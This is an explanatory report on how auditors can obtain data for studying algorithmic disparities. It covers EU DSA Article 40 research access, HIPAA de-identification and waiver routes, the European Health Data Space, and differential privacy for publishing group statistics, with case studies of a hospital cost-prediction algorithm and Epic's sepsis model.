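Once access begins, the platform cannot add its own conditions on the use of personal data. It also cannot ban standard analytical tools or impose deletion rules that hinder the research, unless the reasoned request includes these restrictions. It must supply the documentation needed to understand the data, such as codebooks and records of changes. In the advert study, researchers could learn from a change log that the platform altered its delivery system halfway through the sample.

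The researchers cannot share the records with colleagues outside the application, use them for another project, or show them to peer reviewers. This protects the users but makes it harder to verify the study's findings. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that very sensitive research may need new forms of peer review. For a simple comparison of men and women, reviewers could check most of the work if the researchers published the totals and the analysis code, but they could not check whether the platform had supplied accurate records.

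### When the platform objects

A platform has 15 days from receiving the reasoned request to ask for an amendment. It can do so on the grounds that it does not have access to the data, or that providing them would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.

Users' privacy is not a separate ground for objecting to a request. A platform might argue that user records are confidential information, but the coordinator will already have weighed the risks to users when it approved the request and chose the means of access. The platform also cannot claim that the GDPR prevents it from sharing. According to the delegated regulation's preamble, Article 40(4) places a legal obligation on the platform, which gives it a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, and the requirement for special category data is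 also met. A designated service that has received a reasoned request therefore has much less room than an operator outside the DSA to refuse because its legal basis is uncertain.

Commercial interests also carry less weight than in a voluntary negotiation. Under the preamble, they should not automatically justify refusal, but they may be a reason to change the means of access. If the job platform objects that its advertising prices are a trade secret, the coordinator has to consider whether the platform has substantiated the danger, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards already reduce it. The coordinator might move the price data into a secure environment and leave the rest of the request unchanged.

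If the platform disagrees with the coordinator's decision on the amendment, it can ask for mediation and must pay for it. The coordinator can decline to take part, and may invite the researchers to join. If the parties reach no agreement, the coordinator's decision stands.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, unless it extends the period |
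| Platform asks for an amendment | 15 days |
| Platform asks for mediation after the coordinator's decision | 5 working days |
| Parties appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Up to 40 working days |

These periods add up to about 31 weeks, not counting the time the coordinator takes to decide on the amendment. A platform can also go to court at any point. According to the law firm Matheson's article *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, published on Mondaq, a platform that thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data may have to use the appeal routes in the Irish Broadcasting Act, within tight time limits. A researcher with a two-year grant may not receive the data until the second year.

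### The first year

The rules for non-public data came into force on 29 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, most of them for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The subjects included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. At the roundtable, the platforms said they were willing to cooperate.

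None of the applications had succeeded by 16 September, when Bruns reported Weller's talk. The 80 working days had run out for all 49 by about then, so each had presumably been rejected, withdrawn, returned to the applicants for more work, or given an extension. No approval appears to have become public in October or November either. Applicants can check the portal, where approved requests must appear.

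So far the obstacle has been the vetting of applications. These figures do not show that platforms have blocked the system, because a platform has nothing to object to until a coordinator issues a reasoned request. Weller said that coordinators review applications very closely and go through several rounds with researchers before considering approval. Goanta and Iamnitchi partly blame their own preparation, since they applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, before the authorities had published much guidance. They also point out that incomplete applications take up the time of an authority with limited resources.

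Strict vetting is reasonable for records of what millions of people read and clicked, but it is harder to justify if a request for 2,060 rows without names takes as much effort as one for complete browsing histories. Under the delegated regulation, coordinators are supposed to match the means of access to the sensitivity of the data, and a modest request for outcome data would be a good test of whether they do. Until such a request succeeds, Article 40(4) is worth trying, but an auditor should not rely on it as a project's only source of data.

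### Enforcement on public data

The right to public data has existed since 2023, and there is more evidence of how platforms respond to it. Many provide a research interface that researchers must apply to use. Tech Policy Press' *Researcher Access to Platform Data and the DSA* reports that most platforms' application forms add conditions beyond those in the DSA. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections, delays of weeks or months, and platforms that decide for themselves which account types, fields and historical records count as public.

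A researcher who meets the conditions and still gets no access can complain to a coordinator or the Commission. The Commission doesn't rule on individual cases, but it can act if it suspects a systematic breach. It has opened proceedings that involve access to public data against four companies:

| Company | Steps taken |
|---|---|
| X | Preliminary finding of a breach in July 2024, followed by a final decision and fine; action plan approved in July 2026 |
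| AliExpress | Commitments that the Commission made binding in June 2025 |
| Meta | Preliminary finding of a breach in October 2025 |
| TikTok | Preliminary finding of a breach in October 2025 |

The decision against X was the first finding of non-compliance under the DSA. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that on 15 July 2026, two years after the preliminary finding, the Commission approved the company's plan to comply. A non-compliance decision is final, unlike a preliminary finding, and the Commission mentioned one only against X when it summarised its enforcement in May 2026.

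The Commission is also responsible for enforcing access to non-public data. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which ought to deter companies from refusing a reasoned request outright. But if a dispute took as long as the one with X, the researchers' funding could run out before they saw any records. Peers notes that the courts have not clarified whether individuals can themselves enforce the DSA against large platforms, so a researcher cannot count on suing for the data.

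### ChatGPT as a search engine

Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that in August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. Weller called ChatGPT's label odd, explaining that ChatGPT now includes search functions and that the DSA has no category for very large AI services. Newly designated companies have four months to comply with the additional duties, so OpenAI's should begin around December 2026.

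ChatGPT has less public data than a social network, because it gives most of its answers to one user at a time. Article 40(4) is therefore more promising than a request for public data. Researchers could use it to apply for records of which job vacancies or employers ChatGPT displayed in response to similar searches by women and men. They could also ask for the results of OpenAI's tests of search features, or for refusal rates by language, to see whether ChatGPT refuses harmless questions more often in some languages than in others.

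A request for whole conversations would be hard to defend, because people tell chatbots about their health, finances and relationships, and mention others who never used the service. For the job study, the researchers need only the type of search, the results shown, and the user's group. If OpenAI does not store the type of search separately, someone has to read or classify the conversations to get it. A program could do the classifying in a secure environment and give the researchers only the categories.

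OpenAI might not know a user's gender. The researchers could then fall back on paired tests, with questions that differ only in details suggesting a woman or a man, but these would not show what real users received. OpenAI could also argue that the search engine designation does not cover answers produced without a web search, so a first application would be safer if it focused on the search functions.

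### Systems outside Article 40

Most of the systems discussed so far are not designated services, so Article 40 does not cover them, however many people they affect. Examples include a bank's credit model, a welfare agency's fraud score, a hospital's triage tool and TalentClue, the hiring platform in the Barcelona audit. Designating ChatGPT as a search engine does not extend Article 40 to a lender that uses an OpenAI model to assess applications, because the lender's system is not the designated service.

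Some companies also dispute their designation. Zalando and Amazon lost their challenges in the EU's General Court and have appealed to the Court of Justice. If either company wins, researchers could lose their right to its data.

Even a designated job platform holds only part of the evidence. Its data can show who saw an advert and perhaps who clicked on it, but the employer usually knows whom it interviewed and hired. If women in the example see fewer adverts and employers then reject more of those who apply, researchers could use Article 40 to get data on only the first disparity. A company that sells screening software to thousands of employers could affect more careers than the platform and still have no duty under Article 40 to give researchers data.

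## Health records: HIPAA and the European Health Data Space

Article 40 does not cover a hospital's triage tool, but the hospital's records are unusually useful for an audit. Many American hospitals record race, and they often learn what happened to the patient after the model made its prediction. The Privacy Rule, a regulation under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), is the main federal law on who may see those records.

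### Whom HIPAA binds

The Privacy Rule covers health plans, most healthcare providers, and clearinghouses, which convert billing data between formats. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) calls these covered entities. The rule also binds their business associates, which are companies that handle identifiable health information for them. A firm that runs a risk model on a hospital's records is usually a business associate, and its contract with the hospital limits what it may do with the records. A firm with records from hundreds of hospitals may need permission from each one before giving that hospital's records to an auditor.

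HIPAA does not cover many makers of health apps. If someone downloads a symptom checker whose maker isn't working for a hospital or insurer, HIPAA does not apply to what they type into it. Consumer protection law and state laws, such as Washington's My Health My Data Act, may apply instead. If a hospital hires the same company to offer the app to its patients, HIPAA does apply. An auditor who is told that HIPAA prevents an app maker from sharing data should therefore ask who the company holds the data for.

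The HIPAA Privacy Rule protects information about identifiable people, so it does not cover most totals and averages. HHS gives the example of a health plan reporting that the average age of its members is 45. Totals like the four in the lending example would also fall outside the rule if they described large enough groups of patients.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports overall approval rates from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The same two rates for each racial group would show whether the AI and the reviewers treated the groups differently.

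### Five routes to individual records

An auditor who needs rows has five main routes. Race can stay in the file under all of them.

| Route | What the hospital needs | Dates and places the auditor can get |
|---|---|---|
| Removing 18 identifiers | No actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone | Year, state and, for most areas, the first three digits of the ZIP code |
| Expert determination | A documented finding that the risk of identification is very small | Whatever the expert approves |
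| Limited data set | A data use agreement with the auditor | Full dates, city, state and ZIP code |
| Patient authorisation | Written permission from each patient | Whatever the patients agree to |
| Waiver from a review board | The board's documented approval | Whatever the board finds necessary |

The first two produce de-identified data, which the Privacy Rule no longer protects, so a journalist can use that data as freely as a university can. A limited data set is available only for research, public health or the running of health services, and a board can grant a waiver only for research. HHS defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so an audit with a protocol and a plan to publish should qualify more easily than newspaper reporting.

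### Removing the 18 identifiers

Under this method, known as Safe Harbor, the hospital removes names, contact details, Social Security and medical record numbers, face photographs, fingerprints, and any other unique number or characteristic. It also removes all parts of dates except the year and any location more specific than the state. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people, and it puts everyone aged 90 or over in a single category.

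An auditor can still compare decisions and errors by race, sex, age and diagnosis. The hospital may also give each patient a random code, so the auditor can tell whether 1,000 decisions concern 1,000 people or 400.

Removing dates can hide the cause of a disparity. Suppose a hospital's model denies extra nursing support to 10% of patients in group A and 14% in group B over a year. The developer updated the model on 1 July, and group B's rate was 10% before the update and 18% after it, with equal numbers of patients in each half of the year. Group A's rate stayed at 10%. Without dates, an auditor would see a 4-point gap for the year but could not tell that it had risen from zero to eight points after the update.

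Before removing the dates, the hospital could add columns for the model's version and the number of hours each patient waited for treatment. But HHS says that Safe Harbor doesn't allow parts or derivatives of the listed identifiers, so a cautious hospital might want an expert to approve either column.

Neighbourhood comparisons are mostly impossible, because a three-digit ZIP area can contain both the richest and the poorest parts of a city. The auditor also cannot estimate missing race data with BISG, which needs surnames and addresses.

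In return, patients get much stronger protection. HHS cites estimates that about 0.04% of US residents can be uniquely identified by year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code, compared with more than half by full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code.

### Asking an expert instead

Under expert determination, a person with suitable statistical experience decides how the data must be changed. The expert must find that the risk of the anticipated recipient identifying anyone is very small, and must document the methods and results. HHS sets no numerical threshold for that risk and does not require the expert to hold a particular degree. Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because new data and techniques can make identification easier.

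The expert can keep exact weeks if the file has no small geographic areas, or keep small areas if the dates are imprecise. HHS allows the same recipient to receive two versions, each coarsened differently, if nobody could combine them to identify a patient. An auditor could use one to study timing and the other to study neighbourhoods, but couldn't study how timing and neighbourhood interact.

The auditor should tell the expert which comparison matters before the expert chooses a method. Suppose the expert wants at least ten people to share each combination of group, age band and district, and there are 400 combinations of age band and district. Group A's 8,000 patients average 20 per combination, but group B's 2,000 average five. Deleting the small combinations would remove most of group B and little of group A. Merging districts would protect the same patients without removing them from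 the audit.

Altering values at random is another option, but doing this to the race or decision column would distort the gap. An expert can usually leave both columns unchanged and alter the details that would help someone recognise a patient, such as age or place.

### Limited data sets

A limited data set is still protected health information, but the hospital can share it without asking patients or obtaining a waiver. It leaves out names, street addresses, phone numbers and other direct identifiers. Accountable's *45 CFR 164.514 Explained*, a guide from a compliance company, says it may keep dates of service, city, state and ZIP code. This is the best compromise for many disparity audits because an auditor can still check whether the gap appeared after an update, whether one group waits longer at night, and whether patients from poorer ZIP codes do worse.

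In the data use agreement, the auditor has to:

- use the data only for the agreed purposes, and limit who can receive them;
- protect the data and report any use that the agreement does not allow;
- hold any subcontractor to the same terms;
- make no attempt to identify or contact anyone.

The last condition bars the auditor from interviewing patients the model turned down and from matching the file to a register that lists people by name. If the audit needs data on deaths after discharge, the hospital has to add it before sharing the file.

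According to NIH (2019), guidance from the US National Institutes of Health, a hospital that knows of a recipient's pattern of serious violations of the agreement must try to stop them. If it fails, it must cut off the data and notify HHS. A recipient that is itself a covered entity also violates the Privacy Rule by breaking the agreement. Newspapers and most universities' social science departments are not covered entities, so the agreement matters to them mainly as a contract, and a hospital may reasonably ask for it to include penalties.

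A limited data set also saves the hospital some paperwork. Patients can normally ask for a list of certain disclosures of their records made in the previous six years, but HHS exempts disclosures of limited data sets to researchers. Researchers can mention this exemption to a hospital that objects to the administrative work.

### Authorisation and waiver

With each patient's written authorisation, an auditor can receive names, link records and ask patients what happened to them. The authorisation can last until the study ends, and patients can sign it together with their consent to take part. Authorisation works well for a small follow-up study, but for measuring a gap it has the same weakness as consent under the GDPR, because the patients who sign may differ from those who don't.

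A waiver avoids that problem by letting the hospital include everyone. An institutional review board, which approves research on people, or a privacy board can grant one if the study meets three criteria:

- The risk to patients' privacy is minimal. The researchers need a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as the research allows, and written assurances against reuse.
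- The study could not practicably be done without the waiver.
- The study could not practicably be done without identifiable information.

An auditor can support the second criterion by showing that the sample includes 50,000 patients, some of whom have moved or died, and by calculating how refusals would distort the gap. For the third, the auditor has to name the step that needs identifiers, such as using addresses to estimate race or matching patients to a death register. If there is no such step, the board can suggest a limited data set instead. The waiver permits the most complete analysis of the whole patient population, but only if the auditor can show that less access would not be enough.

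Researchers can also look at records on the hospital's premises to prepare a protocol, if they promise not to take any protected information away. An auditor could use such a visit, before applying for the data, to count the cases in each group and check whether the hospital kept the model's scores.

### Permission without a duty

All five routes permit the hospital to share records, but none requires it to. HIPAA requires disclosure only to patients who ask for their own records and to HHS when it investigates compliance. A hospital can therefore refuse an application that meets every condition, to avoid the cost, the risk of a lawsuit or embarrassment.

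The vendor's contract with the hospital may also treat risk scores as confidential or restrict what the hospital publishes about the product's performance. A review board can't waive such a clause. When a hospital says it "can't" share data because of HIPAA, the auditor should ask which of HIPAA's conditions the request fails to meet. If it meets them all, the obstacle is the hospital's own choice or its contract with the vendor.

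Two well-known checks of medical algorithms avoided this obstacle because the researchers were working with, or for, a hospital that used the product.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Three of the four researchers had posts at teaching hospitals in Boston. The team worked with the hospital, whose data contained risk scores, insurance claims, diagnoses, laboratory results and self-reported race. The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

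Patients scoring above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for review. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

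The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so an auditor with only scores and costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a patient with low predicted costs could be seriously ill.

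Obermeyer and colleagues then trained their own models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Doctors' judgment corrected little of the original bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

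Most of this needed little identifying information. The researchers compared yearly scores with yearly measures of health, so a file without exact dates or addresses could have supported the main finding. The hospital would have had to join each patient's scores, claims and laboratory results before removing the identifiers. The extra health columns are therefore more useful than ZIP codes to an auditor negotiating with a reluctant hospital.

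The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%. That figure comes from the manufacturer's data and does not measure how many more Black patients hospitals later enrolled. News reports identified the product as Optum's Impact Pro. In October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, to investigate and to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate.

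### The check on Epic's sepsis model

Epic sells electronic health record software, including a model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The researchers worked at the university, whose hospital already had the model's scores and the patients' records, so they did not need Epic to supply either.

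The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, so it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis, according to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions.

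Epic had reported better results, partly because it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The definition can also affect measured disparities. If doctors record sepsis less consistently in one group, the measured error rates will differ between groups even when the model performs equally well for both.

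Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), it trains on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But when the researchers set the alert to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

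The 2026 study also shows how several hospitals can cooperate without pooling records. A review board at each site approved the research and waived consent. Each site ran the analysis on its own patients, and the researchers combined only the results.

For the fairness audit, the researchers calculated the AUC by age, sex, race and ethnicity at each site. Performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they saw no major departure from that pattern. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because the AUC measures ranking across all thresholds, not whether the alert misses more septic patients in one group at the threshold it uses.

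The site-by-site numbers were also small. Michigan had 137 visits by Black patients with sepsis and 1,078 by white patients. If the alert catches 60% of cases in both groups, the margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 137 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,078) ≈ 8.7 percentage points

The four sites together had 1,824 and 4,782 such visits, and combining them would reduce the margin to about 2.6 points. Each hospital would have to share only its counts of caught and missed cases by race, not patient records. The combined figure would still need checking against each site's own figure, because the alert threshold and the mix of patients differed between sites.

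The study counted a visit as sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so patients whose infection was overlooked were counted as not having sepsis. If staff overlook sepsis more often in one group, the model could miss those patients too and still look fair. Better access to the same records wouldn't reveal this, so researchers would need doctors to review a sample of charts, including those of patients who were never treated.

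### What American law asks of hospitals and developers

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes almost every hospital. A 2024 HHS rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", from simple scoring charts to AI. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure those attributes, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

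Looking for such inputs, as the rule requires, can still miss bias involving a trait that the tool doesn't use. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used age and sex but not race, so a hospital would have had to examine it but might have checked only for bias by age and sex. The general ban on discrimination still covers a tool that harms Black patients through another variable. But someone has to compare outcomes to find that harm, and the rule neither requires this comparison nor gives outsiders the data to make it.

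The decision-support duties remain in place in late 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity but not these duties. Enforcement is less certain, because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, the kind of case that evidence of a gap in outcomes usually supports. An auditor can still send evidence of a disparity to HHS's civil rights office, but a quick investigation is unlikely.

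A separate rule required developers to disclose information about their models. It applied through the certification programme for health record software run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS. Certification is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified software. Since January 2025, certified software offering a predictive tool has had to show its users 31 "source attributes", including the tool's funding, training data, known risks and performance, and how the developer monitors it. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the attributes also covered validation across demographic groups.

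ONC is abolishing this requirement, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, on 28 December 2026 under a rule called HTI-5. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. It decided to remove only 14, but kept its plan to drop the AI disclosures.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the disclosures' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee these tools.

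The critics have the better argument on disparities. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves Section 1557 as the remaining safeguard. But under that rule a hospital is supposed to find out whether a tool uses race or disability as an input, and the disclosures were a convenient place to check. From 28 December, a hospital will depend on what its contract requires the developer to disclose.

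The loss to outside auditors is less direct, because the disclosures went to software users, not the public. A cooperating hospital could save the current disclosures before the deadline. An auditor could then compare the developer's own account of how the model performed for each group with the hospital's outcomes.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, created by Regulation (EU) 2025/327, requires holders of health data to make it available for approved secondary uses, meaning uses other than treating the patient. The regulation took effect in March 2025, but its rules on secondary use mostly apply from 26 March 2029. The rules for some categories of data, including genomic data, apply from March 2031.

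| | HIPAA's research routes | European Health Data Space |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access | The hospital, with a review board for a waiver | A national health data access body |
| Must the holder provide the data? | No | Yes, once the access body has approved the application |
| Makers of wellness apps | Mostly outside the law | Included, apart from very small companies |
| Where the auditor analyses records | Depends on the route and agreement | In a secure environment |
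| Available | Now | Mostly from March 2029 |

An auditor will apply to the access body for a data permit. The regulation's list of permitted purposes includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems and medical devices, as part of scientific research on health or care. A study of whether a triage model misses more sick women than men should qualify. The application has to explain the purpose, the data needed and the safeguards, and justify using pseudonymised records if anonymous ones would not be enough.

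The access body normally has three months to decide on an application. The holder then has three months to deliver the data, and the access body has another two to make them available. An application submitted on the first day could lead to data in about late November 2029, or later if the authorities use their extensions. The auditor will work on the records inside the secure environment and can take out only results that contain no personal data. The auditor must make the results public within 18 months of finishing, which should prevent a repeat of the Latin American audit whose report remains secret.

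The regulation also provides for a simpler "health data request", which produces only anonymous statistics and suits the first stage of an audit. An auditor could ask how many patients a triage model sent home, by sex and age band, and how many of them returned as emergencies within a week. The access body would do the counting, so the hospital could not choose favourable categories. The count would use patients' exact dates, but the auditor would not see them.

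The regulation covers only data that holders already have, so a risk score that the software displayed and then deleted is unavailable even with a permit. Many European health systems don't record ethnicity, and the regulation doesn't require hospitals to do so. If the holder or vendor claims trade secrets, the access body must protect them, and it can refuse access if no safeguard would be sufficient.

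Patients will have a right to opt out of secondary use. This respects their wishes more than HIPAA's waiver does, but it can distort an audit in the same way as selective consent. In the nursing example, the gap would shrink from 4 points to about 1.5 if 20% of the group B patients whom the model turned down opted out and nobody else did. An auditor should ask the access body how many people in each group opted out. The access body probably cannot say how many of them the model had turned down, so the auditor would have to show how much the gap could change under different assumptions about that number.

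The permit legally requires data holders to supply the data, but the auditor still needs a legal basis under the GDPR for analysing them, normally public task or legitimate interest. Until 2029, access depends on national arrangements. Finland's are among the closest to the new system. Its permit authority, Findata, already grants researchers access to health and social records and provides a secure environment for analysing them.

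## Publishing group statistics under differential privacy

Totals by group are usually the easiest data for an operator to release, whether the request goes to a lender or to a European health data access body. But totals can still reveal what happened to one person, and the usual ways of preventing this can hide disparities between groups.

### How totals leak

An operator that reports 280 refusals, and then 279 after one person leaves, is open to a differencing attack, in which someone subtracts one total from another to isolate an individual. If the operator answers questions on demand, the attacker can do this without waiting for anyone to leave, by asking how many people in group B were refused and then asking again with 58-year-old women in one postcode left out. If group B includes only one such woman, the difference between the answers shows whether she was refused.

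The older remedy is to suppress small cells, for example by withholding any count below 10. On its own this often fails:

| Age | Refusals in group B |
|---|---|
| 18–34 | 121 |
| 35–49 | 96 |
| 50–64 | 59 |
| 65 and over | Under 10 |
| All ages | 280 |

The three visible counts add up to 276, so the missing one is 4. To prevent this, the operator has to withhold a second count, then check that none of its other tables reveals either number. Each additional table makes that check harder. In a test of its own published 2010 tables, the US Census Bureau reconstructed approximate records for all 308,745,538 people in the census.

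Suppression also removes the groups an auditor may care about most. Small cells are rarely a random selection, so the gaps are hard to correct for.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Instead of withholding counts, differential privacy adds noise to limit how much they depend on any one person. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, give the standard definition:

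Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ are datasets that differ only in one person's records, M is the procedure that produces the published result, and S is any set of possible results. The inequality must hold for every such pair, including with D and D′ swapped. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so one person's presence can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely. At ε = 0.05 the factor is 1.05, and at ε = 5 it is 148. The term δ allows a very small probability of exceeding that limit. Some kinds of noise need it, but the kind in the examples below does not.

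Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 14% chance that an applicant in group B was refused, and knows the result of everyone else in the group. An exact count of refusals would reveal the applicant's result. A noisy count at ε = 0.5 could raise the neighbour's estimate to no more than 21%, or lower it to no less than 9%.

Differential privacy limits how much a study's results can change when one person's data is added or removed. It does not protect people from conclusions about their group. If another lender reads that group B is refused more often and becomes wary of its members, the guarantee still holds, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without any one applicant's data.

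### How much noise a count needs

The amount of noise depends on ε and on sensitivity, which is the most that one person can change the answer. Adding or removing one person changes a count of refused people by at most 1. The Laplace mechanism, a common way to add noise, works like this:

published count = true count + random noise of scale (sensitivity ÷ ε)

standard deviation of the noise = √2 × sensitivity ÷ ε

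The noise is as likely to be negative as positive, and large values are rarer than small ones. At ε = 0.5, its standard deviation is about 2.8 people, and 95% of the time it changes the count by no more than 6. If the operator counts applications instead, and each person can submit up to three, the sensitivity is 3 and the standard deviation rises to 8.5.

This table compares the noise with chance variation in groups of different sizes. It assumes that the group sizes are public and that the refusal rate is 10% in group A and 14% in the others:

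| Group | Standard error from chance variation | Standard deviation from noise at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, 8,000 people | 0.34 points | 0.04 points |
| Group B, 2,000 people | 0.78 points | 0.14 points |
| Subgroup of 200 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Subgroup of 40 | 5.5 points | 7.1 points |

The overall gap barely changes, and its 95% interval still runs from 2.3 to 5.7 points. This is consistent with Zaccour and colleagues' simulations.

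The added noise may hide a finding about a small group. Suppose the 40 people are disabled women in group B, and the system refused 12 of them, or 30%. The published count would usually fall between 6 and 18, which gives a refusal rate of 15% to 45%. An auditor who saw 6 would conclude that the system treated these women much like the rest of group B. Forty people are too few for a precise estimate even without noise, but here the noise adds more uncertainty than chance does.

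Suppose an auditor wants refusal counts by group, sex, four age bands and disability, which makes 32 cells. Each person falls into only one cell, so the whole table uses no more of the privacy budget than a single count. But adding up the 16 cells for group B also combines their noise, giving the total a standard deviation of 11 people, compared with 2.8 for a single count. If the overall gap is the main question, the auditor should request that total separately and give it its own share of the budget.

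### Why questions use up the budget

When an operator answers several questions about the same people, the values of ε add up. Without a limit on the total, an attacker could ask for the same count 100 times and average the answers. The standard deviation of the noise would fall from 2.8 people to 0.28, and rounding the average would usually give the true count. The total ε would be 50, which gives hardly any protection.

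*A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, kept by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, gives the privacy-loss limits (ε) that companies have used. Google's reports on movement during the COVID-19 pandemic used ε = 0.44 per measure, and each user could contribute to six measures a day, for a daily total of 2.64. A LinkedIn service that lets marketers ask about the people who engage with their posts uses ε = 0.15 per question, but one analyst's monthly allowance adds up to 34.9. LinkedIn also gives the same answer to a question repeated on the same day, so that analysts can't average away the noise.

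Now suppose the lender allows a total of ε = 0.5 and the auditor splits it equally among ten questions. The noise on each count has a standard deviation of 28 people, and the interval for the overall gap widens to about 0.7 to 7.3 points. With twenty questions, the interval includes zero. An auditor should therefore decide which comparisons matter before asking any questions. Finding the cause of a disparity often takes many exploratory comparisons, so noisy totals are poorly suited to it. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, could hardly have traced the bias in the hospital algorithm to medical costs with only ten questions.

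### Adding noise to results or to records

In these examples, the operator holds accurate records and adds noise only to the results. The alternative is to add noise to each person's record before anyone analyses it. Apple does this on users' devices, and LinkedIn does it with members' survey answers about their race. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), who work at LinkedIn, argue in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that this gives a stronger guarantee because it protects each record before any calculation begins.

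Randomly changing individual records is much less accurate than adding noise to the total at the same ε. Suppose the lender randomly changes some of its decision records so that each has a 62% chance of showing the true decision, which corresponds to ε = 0.5. An auditor who knows that percentage can correct for the average error, but the estimated number of refusals in group B still has a standard deviation of about 88 people, or 4.4 percentage points, compared with 0.14 percentage points when the lender adds noise to the total.

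Adding noise to individual records makes sense when people don't want the organisation collecting their data to know the truth. A lender already knows whom it refused, so an auditor seeking decision data should ask for noise to be added to the results instead.

### Facebook's dataset of shared links

The best-known release of this kind to academics began in April 2018, when Facebook agreed to share data for research on social media and elections through an organisation called Social Science One. Its founders expected the work to take two months, but it took twenty. In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily blame much of the delay on Facebook's reading of the GDPR and of its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The company sometimes argued that these barred researchers from analysing individual-level data even after de-identification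 or aggregation. King and Persily disagreed but accepted differential privacy as "a technological solution to a political problem".

The partners had first planned to use k-anonymity, which requires several people to share each combination of characteristics, but dropped it after privacy specialists objected that it gave no substantial guarantee. *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release* (Messing, 2020) describes the resulting dataset, which Messing's team at Facebook launched in January 2020. It covered 38 million web addresses and showed how often users saw, clicked and shared them, by month, country, age and gender. For the United States, it also grouped users by political leaning.

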